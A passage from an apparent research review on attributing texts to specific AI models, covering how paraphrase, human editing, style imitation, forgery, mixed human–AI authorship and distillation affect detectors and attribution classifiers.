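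Accuracy on paraphrased answers without surface cues fell further, from 55.9% to 51.1%, when the test prompts came from a collection that the classifier had not trained on. The two sizes of Llama 3.1 were already hard to tell apart, and full paraphrase reduced accuracy to 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was higher for Persian and Chinese answers, at 67% even after full paraphrase and the removal of surface cues.

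The amount of text limits all of these results, as the n in the formula suggests. Modarres and colleagues tested the classifier on excerpts from answers of at least 400 words, using the paraphrased version without surface cues. Accuracy was about 22% with 50 words from the beginning or middle, 27% with 50 words from the end, and about 50% with the full answer. An accuracy of 22% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 2, so a single paraphrased paragraph is nearly worthless as evidence of its source. The end of an answer was the most informative part at every excerpt length, even with the last 15 words removed.

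The model's task affected accuracy even more than paraphrase did. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol draft 40 prompts for each of five kinds of task, trained the classifier on the other prompt collections, and tested it on unedited answers. Accuracy was 95% for argument and advice, 88% for creative writing and 85% for explanations, but only 39% when the model had to combine supplied sources and 36% when it had to rewrite a supplied text. A model that rewrites someone else's passage makes few choices of its own, so d is small even before any editing.

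In the bus-route briefing, Model A expanded five points into 1,000 words and added an argument, a kind of task that leaves a strong fingerprint. Model B only polished the text, so it may be harder to name even though its wording came last. The averages also combine models with different recognition rates. The classifier recognised 75% of Claude Haiku 4.5's rewrites but only 12.5% of GPT-4.1's, the rate expected from guessing. Each figure is based on 40 texts, and without the matching false positive rates, a high figure may only mean that the classifier often labelled texts "Claude".

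Paraphrase did much more damage in a second study. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, used passages about financial risk from seven models, so guessing would score 14%. One classifier, built on word frequencies, was trained only on the original passages and then tested on identifying the source of rewritten ones. Armstrong also tested a cautious method that lists plausible sources and is designed to include the true one 95% of the time on familiar text. It gives an answer only when the list contains exactly one source.

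| Version of the passage | Word-based classifier names the right model | Cautious method commits to one name | Cautious method commits to a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 94.7% | 0.4% |
| Translated into another language and back | 96.7% | 72.7% | 0.4% |
| Paraphrased by a model from another family | 53.1% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| Rewritten in the style of human company filings | 29.0% | 54.7% | 40.8% |

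Armstrong's passages were easier to attribute than the answers in the first study, but paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 46 points, compared with 10 for the answers. A likely reason is that Armstrong trained his word-based classifier without any rewritten passages. Modarres and colleagues recomputed the features for each version of the answers and appear to have trained their classifier on the same kind of edited text that they tested it on. When Armstrong added some examples of each kind of rewriting to the training of a similar classifier based on runs of characters, its accuracy rose from 51.0% to 99.8% on paraphrased passages and from 49.0% to 99.3% on restyled ones.

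The rewriting had therefore removed very little of the information about the source. It had changed the form of that information, while the classifier still relied on the old patterns. In principle, an investigator could identify the source of a paraphrased text by paraphrasing samples from every candidate and retraining the classifier on them, but would need to know roughly how the disputed text had been changed. When Armstrong trained the classifier on the other kinds of rewriting but not on restyled passages, its accuracy on those passages was 83.4%. Even this figure may overstate how well the method works, because all four of his kinds of rewriting came from similar instructions to language models.

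The abstentions matter more for anyone facing an accusation. After an ordinary paraphrase, the cautious method nearly always gave no answer, as it should. After restyling, it named a single model for more than half the passages, and three quarters of those names were wrong. For the worst-affected source, it gave a wrong name 86% of the time. Abstaining therefore protects only against edits that make the method uncertain, and restyling can instead make text closely match what the classifier has learned to associate with another model.

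None of the rewriting hid that a model had written the passages. Armstrong measured AI detection on the same texts, and AUROC stayed above 99.99% in every version. This was an easy comparison because the human texts were paragraphs from company filings and the AI texts were summaries. Even so, a report that a paraphrased text is "certainly AI" may be right while the model it names is little better than a guess.

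### When people do the editing

Every result so far concerns a model rewriting another model's text. In offices and schools, the editor is often a person, but the studies of human editing have measured only whether text can be identified as AI-generated, not which model wrote it.

For *Beemo*, Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) collected 2,187 texts from ten open models and had 25 experienced editors improve them. The editors corrected factual errors, cut repetition, reworded stiff phrasing and made the prose flow. The guidelines recommended changing 20–40% of each text, but the editors changed an average of 70%, and some reported that rewriting a whole section worked better than repairing it. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 edited the same texts for comparison, GPT-4o changed about 60% and Llama 3.1 about 80%.

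Expert editing lowered the AUROC of Binoculars, a widely used open detector, from 83.9% to 61.2%, where 50% is no better than guessing. Editing by GPT-4o lowered it to 78.2%, and editing by Llama to 79.9%. Another detector, which scores only how probable the text is under the Qwen2-7B model, did better, but expert editing still lowered its AUROC the most. It fell from 87.8% to 78.0% after expert editing, 81.3% after GPT-4o and 84.5% after Llama. Text edited by Llama was easier to recognise as AI than text edited by the experts, even though Llama changed more of it.

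The formula accounts for this if the two candidates are "a model" and "a person" instead of models A and B. Words from another model still favour "a model", so e stays positive however much that model rewrites, while words from a human editor favour "a person" and cancel part of the evidence. The amount of editing matters less than its source. In the expert-edited texts, most detectors distinguished the edited version from the original about equally well whether the editor had changed 20–40% or 60–80% of the text.

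*Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test with a different result. Five people each edited 50 texts from six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed more than half of every text. A standard detector still identified the human-edited texts with high accuracy. Commercial tools for disguising AI text reduced its accuracy far more. Across all types of alteration combined, the detector's AUROC fell from 91.3% to 62.7%.

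Editors in both studies changed most of the text, so the quantity of editing can't explain the disagreement, but the instructions might. *Triospect* asked its editors for equal amounts of synonym replacement, syntax changes and sentence reordering, with the meaning kept intact. *Beemo* asked professionals to make the text better, which meant finding and removing the features that readers associate with AI. The *Beemo* editors were also native English speakers with experience of correcting model output, while the *Triospect* editors were native Chinese speakers, two of them computer scientists. The source models and the texts differed too, and 250 texts are too few to settle the matter. In practice, the *Beemo* result is the safer guide to a text that a skilled editor has revised.

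Most people edit lightly enough to leave some of a model's style in place. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, 81 participants spent at least two minutes revising each of several drafts of about 150 words, such as wedding vows or an apology, which one OpenAI model had written from their notes. Their revisions moved the text towards their own style by about half a standard deviation, but the results still resembled other participants' edited texts more than the participants' own unassisted writing. The participants nonetheless judged the edited texts just as representative of their personal style as the texts they had written alone. A writer's feeling that an edited text is her own is therefore weak evidence that the model's traces are gone.

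No published study appears to measure how often a method identifies the right model after people have edited the model's output. Artemova and colleagues list attribution as future work, and Modarres and colleagues acknowledge that their transformations don't capture the full range of human editing. *OpenTuringBench* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025), a benchmark for attribution, includes a test called "human-content revision", but there models revise what people wrote. Researchers could make a first measurement with the *Beemo* texts, since each came from one of ten known models and has a version edited by an expert, though there are only about 220 texts per model.

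Until someone runs such a test, the formula supports only a cautious prediction. A human editor's words resemble neither model A nor model B in particular, so they should be close to neutral between the two. Human editing might therefore weaken attribution gradually, as in the second and third rows of the first table, even when it cancels much of the evidence for AI detection. Rewriting by another model would leave the text obviously machine-made but make its original model harder to identify, as happened in Armstrong's experiment. The prediction about human editing could fail if skilled editors recognise and delete the habits that distinguish a particular model, because they would be removing the most informative tokens first. The surviving tokens would then have a lower d than the original text, and the evidence would shrink faster than the share of surviving words implies.

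### When the style changes before or after the fact

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of AI detection in Russian text, criticises research on editing for varying how a text is edited but not the conditions under which it was written. One such condition is the requested style. A model imitating a given author produces text with unusual traces before anyone edits it.

The research group Epoch AI tested this with three commercial detectors, in the versions available in June 2026. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote passages in the style of those writers, and then passages on the same topics from a plain request.

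| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged as AI | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

Pangram and GPTZero sometimes labelled a passage "mixed", which Epoch AI counted as a miss because a model had written the whole passage. Accepting those verdicts would lower the missed share to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero. Scientific writing was by far the hardest kind to detect, perhaps because its conventions leave both human and AI authors less room for their own habits. Fiction was the easiest, with 1–5% missed.

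The test didn't cover manual editing or attribution, but its results for each model are relevant to attribution. Pangram missed 20% of Gemini's imitations and 5% of Claude's and GPT's. Originality.ai missed 27% of GPT's, 14% of Gemini's and 12% of Claude's. Since the order changes with the detector, these figures are weak evidence of which model imitates best, but they show that a change of style can hide one model's output from a given detector much more than another's. If an attribution method is similarly uneven, asking for a certain style could shift its errors towards particular models, which an overall accuracy figure would not reveal.

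People can also rewrite a text deliberately to cause a false attribution. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) made attribution classifiers name a chosen model that had no part in the text, with an average success rate of 60.8%. A fingerprint therefore shows which model a text resembles, but it supports a claim about the source only as far as forgery is unlikely. The method described earlier names model A for 90% of A's texts and 1% of all others, giving a likelihood ratio of 90. If 5% of the other texts had been rewritten to look like A's, with that average success rate, the false positive rate would rise to about 4% and the ratio would fall to 23. Tests on unforged texts can't show how common forgery is, so an investigator has to estimate it from the circumstances, such as who handled the text and who would gain from having model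 A blamed.

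## Texts written jointly by people and models

When people and models write a text together, naming a single author for the whole document will misattribute part of it. Researchers have therefore tried to determine where the author changes, how much an AI changed a person's draft, and who supplied the ideas rather than the prose. Their methods distinguish people from AI but don't yet distinguish between AI models.

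Looking for boundaries between human and model writing makes sense only for spliced texts. For texts that a model has polished throughout, *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the model changed.

### Finding where the author changes

Segmentation means marking the start and end of each passage that an AI wrote. One approach labels every token as human or AI and joins neighbouring tokens that have the same label. If a classifier labels each token separately, though, one odd word can split a passage in two. Sai Teja, Siva Gopala Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *DAMASHA*, reduce this problem with a conditional random field, a final layer that scores whole sequences of labels:

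score of a sequence = sum of the scores of its labels + sum of the scores of the steps between neighbouring labels

Suppose the label "human" always scores 0, the label "AI" scores 2, 2, −1, 2 and 2 on five successive tokens, and each change of label subtracts 1 from the total. Switching to "human" for only the third token gives 8 − 2 = 6, while keeping "AI" throughout gives 7, so the system labels all five tokens "AI".

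The best version of this system labelled 98.28% of tokens correctly, but it did far worse at identifying passages. The researchers measured the overlap between each true passage and each predicted one as the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either. Even when an overlap of at least 0.3 counted as a match, the system found only 45.75% of the AI passages, and only 41.43% of the passages it marked matched a true one. Most of the texts contained deliberate damage such as misspellings, so undamaged documents may be easier to label.

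A token score can hide missed short passages because long passages contain most of the tokens. Suppose a 1,000-word text contains an AI passage of 480 words and two inserted AI sentences of 10 words each. A system that marks the long passage perfectly but misses both sentences labels 98% of the words correctly, yet finds only one of the three AI passages. In a dispute about one of the inserted sentences, the 98% score would not show that the system had missed it.

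In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) treat segmentation more like finding objects in a photograph. Their system proposes passages, each with a start, an end and a confidence score. They trained and tested it on English and Russian texts in which every character has a label. In some of the mixed texts, a model had filled gaps in human writing or continued it. In others, a person had edited a model's draft. They measured average precision, which approaches 1 when a system finds nearly all the passages and gives its false alarms low confidence.

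The best version scored 0.90 on the whole collection, with a required overlap of 0.5. That includes single-author texts, which are probably easier. On mixed texts, it scored 0.84 for filled gaps, 0.86 for continuations and 0.73 for AI drafts that people had edited. The score for edited drafts fell to 0.53 when the researchers averaged over stricter overlaps of up to 0.95, so the system often found roughly the right area but not its exact edges.

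Length matters even more, since the system found 84% of AI passages in texts of up to 200 words but only 15% in texts of 2,000 words or more. At any length, about 95% of the passages it marked were marked correctly. A mark in a long report is therefore fairly good evidence that an AI wrote that passage, but an investigator can conclude almost nothing from the absence of marks.

A simpler task is to name the type of collaboration without locating any passages. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, describe a competition in which systems sorted 140,756 texts into six types. The winner's macro-F1 was 65%, but its results varied enormously by type:

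| True type | Share the winner recognised |
|---|---|
| Deeply mixed, with human and AI parts | 94.8% |
| Human-written, then AI-polished | 85.2% |
| Begun by a person, continued by AI | 73.5% |
| AI-written, then disguised by AI | 68.2% |
| Fully human | 62.7% |
| AI-written, then edited by a person | 2.4% |

The highest figure may overstate the system's ability because all the deeply mixed test texts appear to come from one collection, in which a single Llama model wrote the AI sentences. The system could have succeeded by recognising the collection. The lowest figure is partly due to the training data, in which fewer than 0.5% of the texts were AI drafts that people had edited. Editing an AI draft is still an ordinary way to use a model at work, and the winning system most often mistook such texts for human drafts polished by AI. It also labelled a third of the fully human texts as AI-polished,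 an error rate too high for the label to support an accusation.

### Measuring how much an AI changed a draft

For a text polished by AI, the question is how much the AI changed, and ordinary detectors are bad at measuring this. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had models polish 300 human texts to different degrees and ran twelve detectors on the results. After the lightest polish by GPT-4o, which mostly corrected punctuation and capitals in the paper's example, the detectors flagged between 10% and 75% of the texts as AI. One detector barely distinguished between degrees of polishing, flagging 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% with major polishing.

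EditLens estimates the size of the change from the edited text alone. To train it, Thai and colleagues took human texts from before 2022 and had three models edit them, using instructions from a list of 303 that ranged from fixing grammar to rewriting everything. They had each original, so they could compute how far the edited version had moved from it. They tried two measures:

cosine distance = 1 − similarity of the two texts' embeddings

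soft n-gram change = 1 − share of phrases in the edited text that closely match a phrase in the original

The second measure counts near-synonyms as matches and is zero if the model only deletes text. On both measures, the researchers treated texts with very small changes as fully human and texts with very large changes as fully AI. For soft n-grams, the limits are 0.06 and 0.72, and values between them are scaled linearly from 0 to 1. For example, if 150 of the 200 phrases in an edited text have a match, the raw change is 0.25 and the scaled score is (0.25 − 0.06) ÷ (0.72 − 0.06) = 0.29.

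The researchers then fine-tuned language models to predict the amount of change without seeing the original. Some versions predict the number directly (regression). The best ones divide the range into four buckets, estimate a probability for each, and average the buckets' midpoints weighted by those probabilities. For example, if the midpoints are cosine distances of 0.045, 0.075, 0.105 and 0.135 and the probabilities are 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%, the estimate is 0.087. Averaging keeps some of the model's uncertainty, which choosing the most likely bucket would discard.

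Thai and colleagues report that EditLens achieved an F1 of 95.4% at separating fully human texts from all others and 94.1% at separating fully AI texts from all others. Their two-class F1 of 94.7% is about the average of these two tests. With three classes (human, AI-edited and AI-generated), EditLens had a macro-F1 of 90.4%, compared with 72.7% for the commercial detector GPTZero. AI-edited texts were the hardest to classify, at 86.8%. The three-class score fell to 86.6% on emails, which were missing from the training data, and to 85.0% when an unfamiliar model did the writing and editing.

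These scores show how well EditLens predicts its own measures of change, and people only partly agree with those measures. Three annotators compared pairs of edited texts and chose the one with more AI editing. Their agreement with each other and with cosine distance was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The score also can't show whether a person or a model wrote the first draft. One AI edit raised the score of a human text by 0.38 on average but lowered the score of an AI text by 0.05. Human editing lowered the score of AI drafts by 0.33. A mid-range score could therefore come from a human draft edited by a model or a model's draft edited by a person. A policy that allows AI editing but forbids AI drafting would permit the first text and prohibit the second.

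### Repeated revision and conflicting labels

Real documents often go through several rounds of revision. OpAI-Bench, which counts every word of a rewritten sentence as AI text, applies eight successive AI revisions to human documents. The share of sentences that the model has rewritten rises from 15% to 100%. In each round, the model applies one operation, such as polishing, compressing or expanding, to all the sentences it rewrote earlier and to some it had not yet rewritten.

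Fast-DetectGPT, an open detector that measures how predictable a text is to a language model, flagged the student essays less often after heavy AI editing than before any editing. It flagged 16% of the untouched essays, 20% after the first revision, and 8% after the fourth, when the model had rewritten half the sentences.

The type of edit also affected detection. When Claude Haiku judged essays sentence by sentence, its F1 for AI sentences fell from 66% to 53% in the round that compressed sentences, then rose to 70% in the round that expanded them. Expansion lets a model add its own words, while compression mostly removes words. The test can't fully separate the effect of the type of edit from that of the amount of editing, because compression and expansion each occur in only one round.

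Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested how much a text's starting point affects detection. They took 1,800 human texts and produced three more versions of each with the same model: a new text, a rewrite of the human text, and a rewrite of the new text. They set every detector to flag 1% of human texts and measured how many of the other versions it flagged.

| Detector | New AI text | AI text rewritten by the same model | Human text rewritten by AI |
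|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |

Two detectors designed to find text that a model wrote from scratch still recognise a model's rewrite of its own text, but they usually classify its rewrite of a person's text as human. The person's choices of content probably keep the wording less predictable even after every sentence has changed. Perrone and Romano caution that the rewrites also differed in how much they altered, so who wrote the original may not explain the whole difference. EditLens does much better on AI-edited human text, but it was trained on such texts.

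Some disagreements between studies are about labels rather than detection. For example, a model might polish three sentences in a human essay of 20 sentences and 400 words, changing eight words in all. That is 2% of the essay's words, the same as the median change in OpAI-Bench's lightest revision.

| Rule | Label for this essay |
|---|---|
| Word-by-word comparison | 2% AI |
| OpAI-Bench, by words or sentences | 15% AI |
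| OpAI-Bench, whole document | Contains AI editing |
| Desai and colleagues | AI prose |
| Pangram | Probably human, because the change is below its threshold |

A detector that calls 100 such essays human would score 0% under Desai and colleagues' rule and close to 100% under Pangram's. Desai and colleagues therefore left Pangram out of their comparison on AI-edited human texts. A reported error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the minimum share of AI tokens at which a document counts as AI. Perrone and Romano describe a proposal by Dycke and colleagues that every benchmark state this threshold, which would make differences between scoring rules visible.

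### Separating the ideas from the prose

A rule about wording does not cover who decided what to say. In an experiment by Desai and colleagues, models estimated how much of a document's ideas and how much of its prose came from AI, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An estimate of 0.5 or more counted as "AI". The table compares Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, with two specialised detectors, ProseLens for prose and IdeaLens for ideas. The sample of 860 documents covered all four combinations of human or AI ideas with human or AI prose.

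| Ideas and prose | Fable 5.2 on prose | ProseLens on prose | Fable 5.2 on ideas | IdeaLens on ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, human prose | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| AI ideas, human prose | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 68.0% |
| AI ideas, AI prose | 96.5% | 93.4% | 89.2% | 83.8% |
| Human ideas, AI prose | 81.2% | 48.2% | 99.3% | 93.4% |

Fable 5.2 is weakest on prose that an AI wrote or polished from a person's ideas. Some of its errors on these texts may come from the labels. If a model changed 2% of a text's words, an estimate of 0.02 would be accurate, but the test would count it as wrong because the text is labeled "AI prose".

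Other errors seem to arise because human ideas influence the judgement of the prose. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date from before language models existed as proof that a text was human. But a date is part of the content, which a model can keep while rewriting every sentence. When Opus 5.5 cited such a date for AI prose with human ideas, its accuracy on prose was 35%, compared with 80% otherwise. The dates may not have caused the errors, however, because in a separate test, changing every year to 2026 altered at most four of Opus 5.5's 190 verdicts on prose or on ideas.

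The 98% score for recognising AI ideas in human prose also needs caution. All the scores for this combination are multiples of 2%, which suggests a sample of about 50 texts. Other frontier models scored much lower, with 64% for Opus 5.5 and 30% for Gemini 4 Argon. The texts were all stories that people had written from a model's ideas, so these judgements may be less accurate on a consultant's report, for example.

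Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D2C-Routing*, built a classifier that makes the two judgements separately before combining them. For content, it examines how people and things recur from sentence to sentence and how clauses relate to one another. For expression, it examines word choice, connectives, rhythm and punctuation. It combines the two sets of evidence as

combined evidence = g × content evidence + (1 − g) × expression evidence

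where g is a set of weights between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each text. The final system, which averages several such classifiers, caught 86% of texts on average across the four combinations, at a 1% false positive rate for each. Its hardest task was telling AI content in human wording from fully AI text. The labels may contribute to this, since the data come from *Decoupling Content and Expression*, where "human" wording can be the work of a tool that disguises AI text.

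### Why a percentage of authorship misleads

A teacher or publisher may want to describe a jointly written text with one number, such as "60% AI". Suppose two students each hand in a 500-word essay. The first wrote a complete argument, and a model then reworded every sentence, replacing 350 of the words. The second asked a model for a thesis, four supporting points and their order, then wrote the essay by hand, keeping 25 words from the model's outline.

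| Measure of the AI's share | Human argument, reworded by a model | AI outline, written up by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Words, compared one by one | 70% | 5% |
| Sentences that a model wrote or rewrote | 100% | 0% |
| Ideas | 0% | 100% |
| Average of ideas and sentences | 50% | 50% |

Counting words or sentences makes the first student look dependent on AI and the second almost independent. Counting ideas reverses this. Averaging the two measures gives both students the same score, although they used AI in opposite ways. A different weighting doesn't solve the problem, because the score then depends on the choice of weight, which is a judgement about what matters in an essay and not something a detector can measure. If ideas have weight w and sentences have weight 1 − w, the first essay scores 1 − w and the second scores w. At w = 0.8 the scores are 20% and 80%, and at w = 0.2 they swap.

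Zhao and colleagues object that AI involvement is a property of the writing process, so a score computed from the finished text can't directly recover it. They instead sort texts into four classes: human, lightly polished, restructured by AI, and fully AI. Their data also show that one scale of change doesn't suit every kind of text. They measured the edits between human originals and GPT-4o's versions, relative to length. The value that best separated polishing from restructuring was 0.23 for news articles but 0.61 for five-sentence stories. A score of 0.4 would indicate restructuring in a news article but light polishing in a story.

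Percentages are still useful for narrow questions. "A model changed 70% of the words" is a clear claim if someone has the text from before and after the edit, and a school could set a limit on that percentage. But the percentage doesn't show whether a student's argument is original. To judge that, an assessor needs either a separate finding about the ideas, with its own error rate, or an edit history that shows when each point was added to the document.

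### Naming the model behind each passage

None of these measurements shows which model wrote a text, because the systems were trained on labels that put every model in one "AI" class. They may learn to ignore the differences between models. When Tolstykh and colleagues removed all DeepSeek, Mistral or Llama texts from a whole-text detector's training data, its F1 on AI texts from the missing family fell by about one point at most. This helps with detection, since the system can cope with new models, but it suggests that the detector relies on features the models share rather than the differences needed for attribution.

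Suppose model A writes the first 300 words of a briefing, model B writes the next 300, and a consultant writes the rest. A segmenter that perfectly separated human from AI text would mark the first 600 words as one AI passage. To identify the models, it would also have to find where A's text ends and B's begins, because the evidence for A and for B could cancel out across the whole passage.

In the earlier illustration, a typical token is 2% more probable under the model that wrote it. If A wrote the first half of a text and B the second, with about 400 tokens each, splitting the text at the right boundary gives a likelihood ratio of about 2,980 for A in the first half and for B in the second. If the boundary is placed 100 tokens too late, both ratios fall to about 400, which is still strong evidence. But if B contributed only a 50-token insertion, its ratio is 2.7 even when the insertion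 is marked exactly, and 1.6 if a quarter of the marked tokens are actually A's. Short passages are therefore hard to locate and hard to attribute once located, and the errors from the two steps compound.

A proper test would need documents containing passages of different lengths by a person and at least two models, with the writer of each word labeled. It would have to run attribution on the segmenter's output, including its errors, because results on perfectly divided passages would be too optimistic. It should also report results for each passage, so that readers can see whether attribution fails on short passages even when it succeeds on long ones.

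Even that test would cover only spliced texts. If model B polishes all of model A's draft, every sentence needs one label for the drafter and another for the polisher. OpAI-Bench and ARB can't provide both labels as they stand, because each of their revision histories uses only one model.

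## Related models, unlisted models and direct tests

A method that recognises model A's writing will also tend to attribute text to model A when it came from another model that writes the same way. Two versions of a model from the same lab often write alike because they share training data and methods. Fine-tuning a model on new material can leave most of its writing style unchanged. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", so the student can pick up the teacher's style even if different companies built them. Unrelated models can also come to write alike. Desai and colleagues cite research by Clark and colleagues, who found that recent models from several labs share a dense style that saves tokens but is harder to read.

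Related models still differ somewhat. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers to separate pairs of models, where chance accuracy is 50%. Using all the features, the classifiers reached 61–72% on six pairs of Llama models. On teacher–student pairs, accuracy was 75% for Llama 3.1 8B and its student, 78% for two sizes of Gemma 2, and 99.6% for Mistral NeMo 12B and its student. The Mistral pair was probably easy to separate for a superficial reason, since layout and behaviour alone gave 99.3%. For the other two teacher–student pairs, one unedited answer gives odds of only about 3 to 1 in favour of the right model.

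### When "Claude" could mean Kimi K3

The best judges in the study by Desai and colleagues mistook at least 89% of texts from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 for Claude's. Fable 5.2 named Anthropic for 99.3% of the texts that Claude models had really written. If Claude and Kimi K3 are the only candidates, an answer of "Claude" therefore carries a likelihood ratio of at most

0.993 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 1.12

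If the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability of Claude rises from 50% to 53%. If Claude was nine times as likely, it rises from 90% to 91%.

Averaging over many models hides this problem. Of the 587 texts that Fable 5.2 attributed to Anthropic, 51% came from Anthropic. That implies a false positive rate of about 13% across the 30 models from other labs and a likelihood ratio of about 7.7. An expert who quoted 7.7 when the realistic alternative was Kimi K3 would overstate the evidence nearly sevenfold.

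The confusion mainly affects newer models. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of texts from Kimi K2.5 and 77% from K2.6 to Moonshot, but none from K3. Its accuracy on Alibaba's models fell from 89% for Qwen3.6 27B to 1% for Qwen3.8 27B, and it attributed most of the Qwen3.8 texts to GPT. Because Fable 5.2 could recognise the earlier releases, the sudden drop suggests that the newer ones write differently.

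The timing fits reports of distillation. US agencies said in a joint advisory that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, according to Desai and colleagues. Anthropic reported that Moonshot ran a campaign to extract Claude's outputs between May and July 2026, and K3 came out that July. Anthropic also reported that Zhipu ran a 17-day campaign in June and July, shortly before GLM-5.3 came out in August.

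Two other explanations could produce the same errors. A judge might name a familiar lab whenever it meets a model newer than its training data, or the new models might resemble Claude only because many models now write densely. To test the first, Desai and colleagues measured style without using the judges. They compared how often models used the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentence length and formatting, with a measure called Burrows' Delta:

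distance between two models = average absolute difference between their standardised frequencies

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were closest to a Claude model. All but one of the newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax releases were 0.21–0.24 from their nearest Claude or GPT model. On these features, that is almost as close as two random halves of a single model's texts, which were about 0.2 apart, so the judges were evidently responding to a real resemblance.

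To test the second explanation, the researchers removed the part of each feature that six measures of dense writing could predict. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to Claude in stories, news and op-eds. K3's shift towards Claude was 48% of its original size and GLM-5.3's was 71%, so convergence may account for about half of K3's shift and less of GLM-5.3's.

Distillation is a plausible cause of the rest, but similar style alone wouldn't prove it, and a lack of resemblance doesn't rule it out. Anthropic reported that Alibaba had distilled Claude into Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.7, yet Fable 5.2 still recognised most texts from Qwen3.6 27B as Alibaba's.

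### Can a student's writing reveal its teacher?

Ko and colleagues tried to identify teachers in cases where they already knew the answer. They retrained ATLAS, which learns to imitate each family, on GPT, Claude and Gemini alone. For each text, they measured how much each family's condition raised the average log-probability per token above that of the unmodified Qwen2.5 model. Some conditions might raise the probability of any text, so they standardised this gain using texts from Mistral and Llama:

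score of family k = (gain under k − average gain under k on Mistral and Llama texts) ÷ standard deviation of those gains

The method attributes each text to the family with the highest score. The researchers applied it to 1,997 texts from each of six public models whose developers state which teacher they used. They also counted "rejected" texts, which the unmodified model explained better than any of the three conditions did.

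| Student's base model | Stated teacher | Texts attributed to the teacher's family | Texts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.2 | 93.6% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5 | 87.3% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Claude Opus | 76.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.3% | 1.5% |

In all six cases, more texts were attributed to the teacher's family than to any other. Random guessing among three families would get all six right about once in 729 attempts. Qwen3-8B resembled GPT after training on GPT's outputs and Gemini after training on Gemini's, so the base model doesn't explain the result. However, the success depends on having many texts, because more than a third of the individual texts from the last student in the table were attributed to the wrong family.

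The researchers then examined seven deployed models without assuming that anyone had distilled them. ATLAS attributed 94% of texts from MiniMax-M2.7-Turbo to Claude, along with 85% each from Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 and 64% from GLM-5.1. It attributed 91% from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 56% from MiniMax-M3 to GPT. DeepSeek-V3.2 had no clear match, with 42% of its texts attributed to GPT, 31% to Gemini and 28% to Claude.

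Ko and colleagues are right to describe these results as resemblance. ATLAS, which could choose only among three families, attributed 85% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude, while Fable 5.2, which could name any lab, attributed 77% of K2.6's texts to Moonshot. The studies used different prompts, but both results can be right if K2.6 has a recognisable style of its own that is closer to Claude's than to GPT's or Gemini's. ATLAS can also misattribute texts to Claude for other reasons. Its five-family version attributed 33% of texts from newer Gemini versions to Claude, even on familiar subjects, and the researchers don't suggest that Google trained Gemini on Claude.

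The six successes also can't show how often ATLAS would find a "teacher" for a model that never had one. The best evidence comes from two comparison models with no reported distillation from the three families. ATLAS rejected 68% of the texts from Falcon3-7B and 75% of those from Granite-3.0-8B. But both are small models from 2024, so they may predate much of the recent convergence in style.

Rejection can also detect some texts from unlisted models, which the ratios between families can't do. It rejected between two-thirds and three-quarters of the comparison models' texts, but at most 0.4% of those from the seven deployed models, none of which belonged to a listed family. The check therefore catches many texts from unlisted models that resemble nothing on the list, but almost none from unlisted models that resemble a listed one, and those are the most likely to get someone wrongly accused.

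### What the impossibility argument rules out

In *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) argue that attribution can be impossible even with unlimited text. They build on a 1967 result by Gold about learning languages from examples, treating each model as a "language", the set of all texts it can produce. An investigator sees an endless sequence of one model's texts, in which every text the model can produce appears at least once, and guesses the model after each one. The candidates are "identifiable in the limit" if some method always settles on the right model after finitely many guesses, whatever the order of the texts.

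| Candidates | What distinguishes them | Identifiable in the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many | Which texts they can produce | Not in general |
| Infinitely many | How probable each text is | Not in general |
| A finite list | Which texts they can produce | Yes, if the sets differ |
| A finite list | How probable each text is | Not always |

With infinitely many candidates, a narrower model may always fit the texts seen so far. Suppose one model can write a row of x's of any length, and for every number k there is another that can write at most k of them. If the longest row so far has 50 x's, the unlimited model and the model with a limit of 50 both fit. An investigator who always guesses the smallest limit that fits will keep changing the guess if the unlimited model is the source. An investigator who settles on the unlimited model can be wrong forever, because it could also have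 written anything a limited model writes. Cebrian and colleagues compare the limited models to versions that someone has fine-tuned to produce a narrower range of texts.

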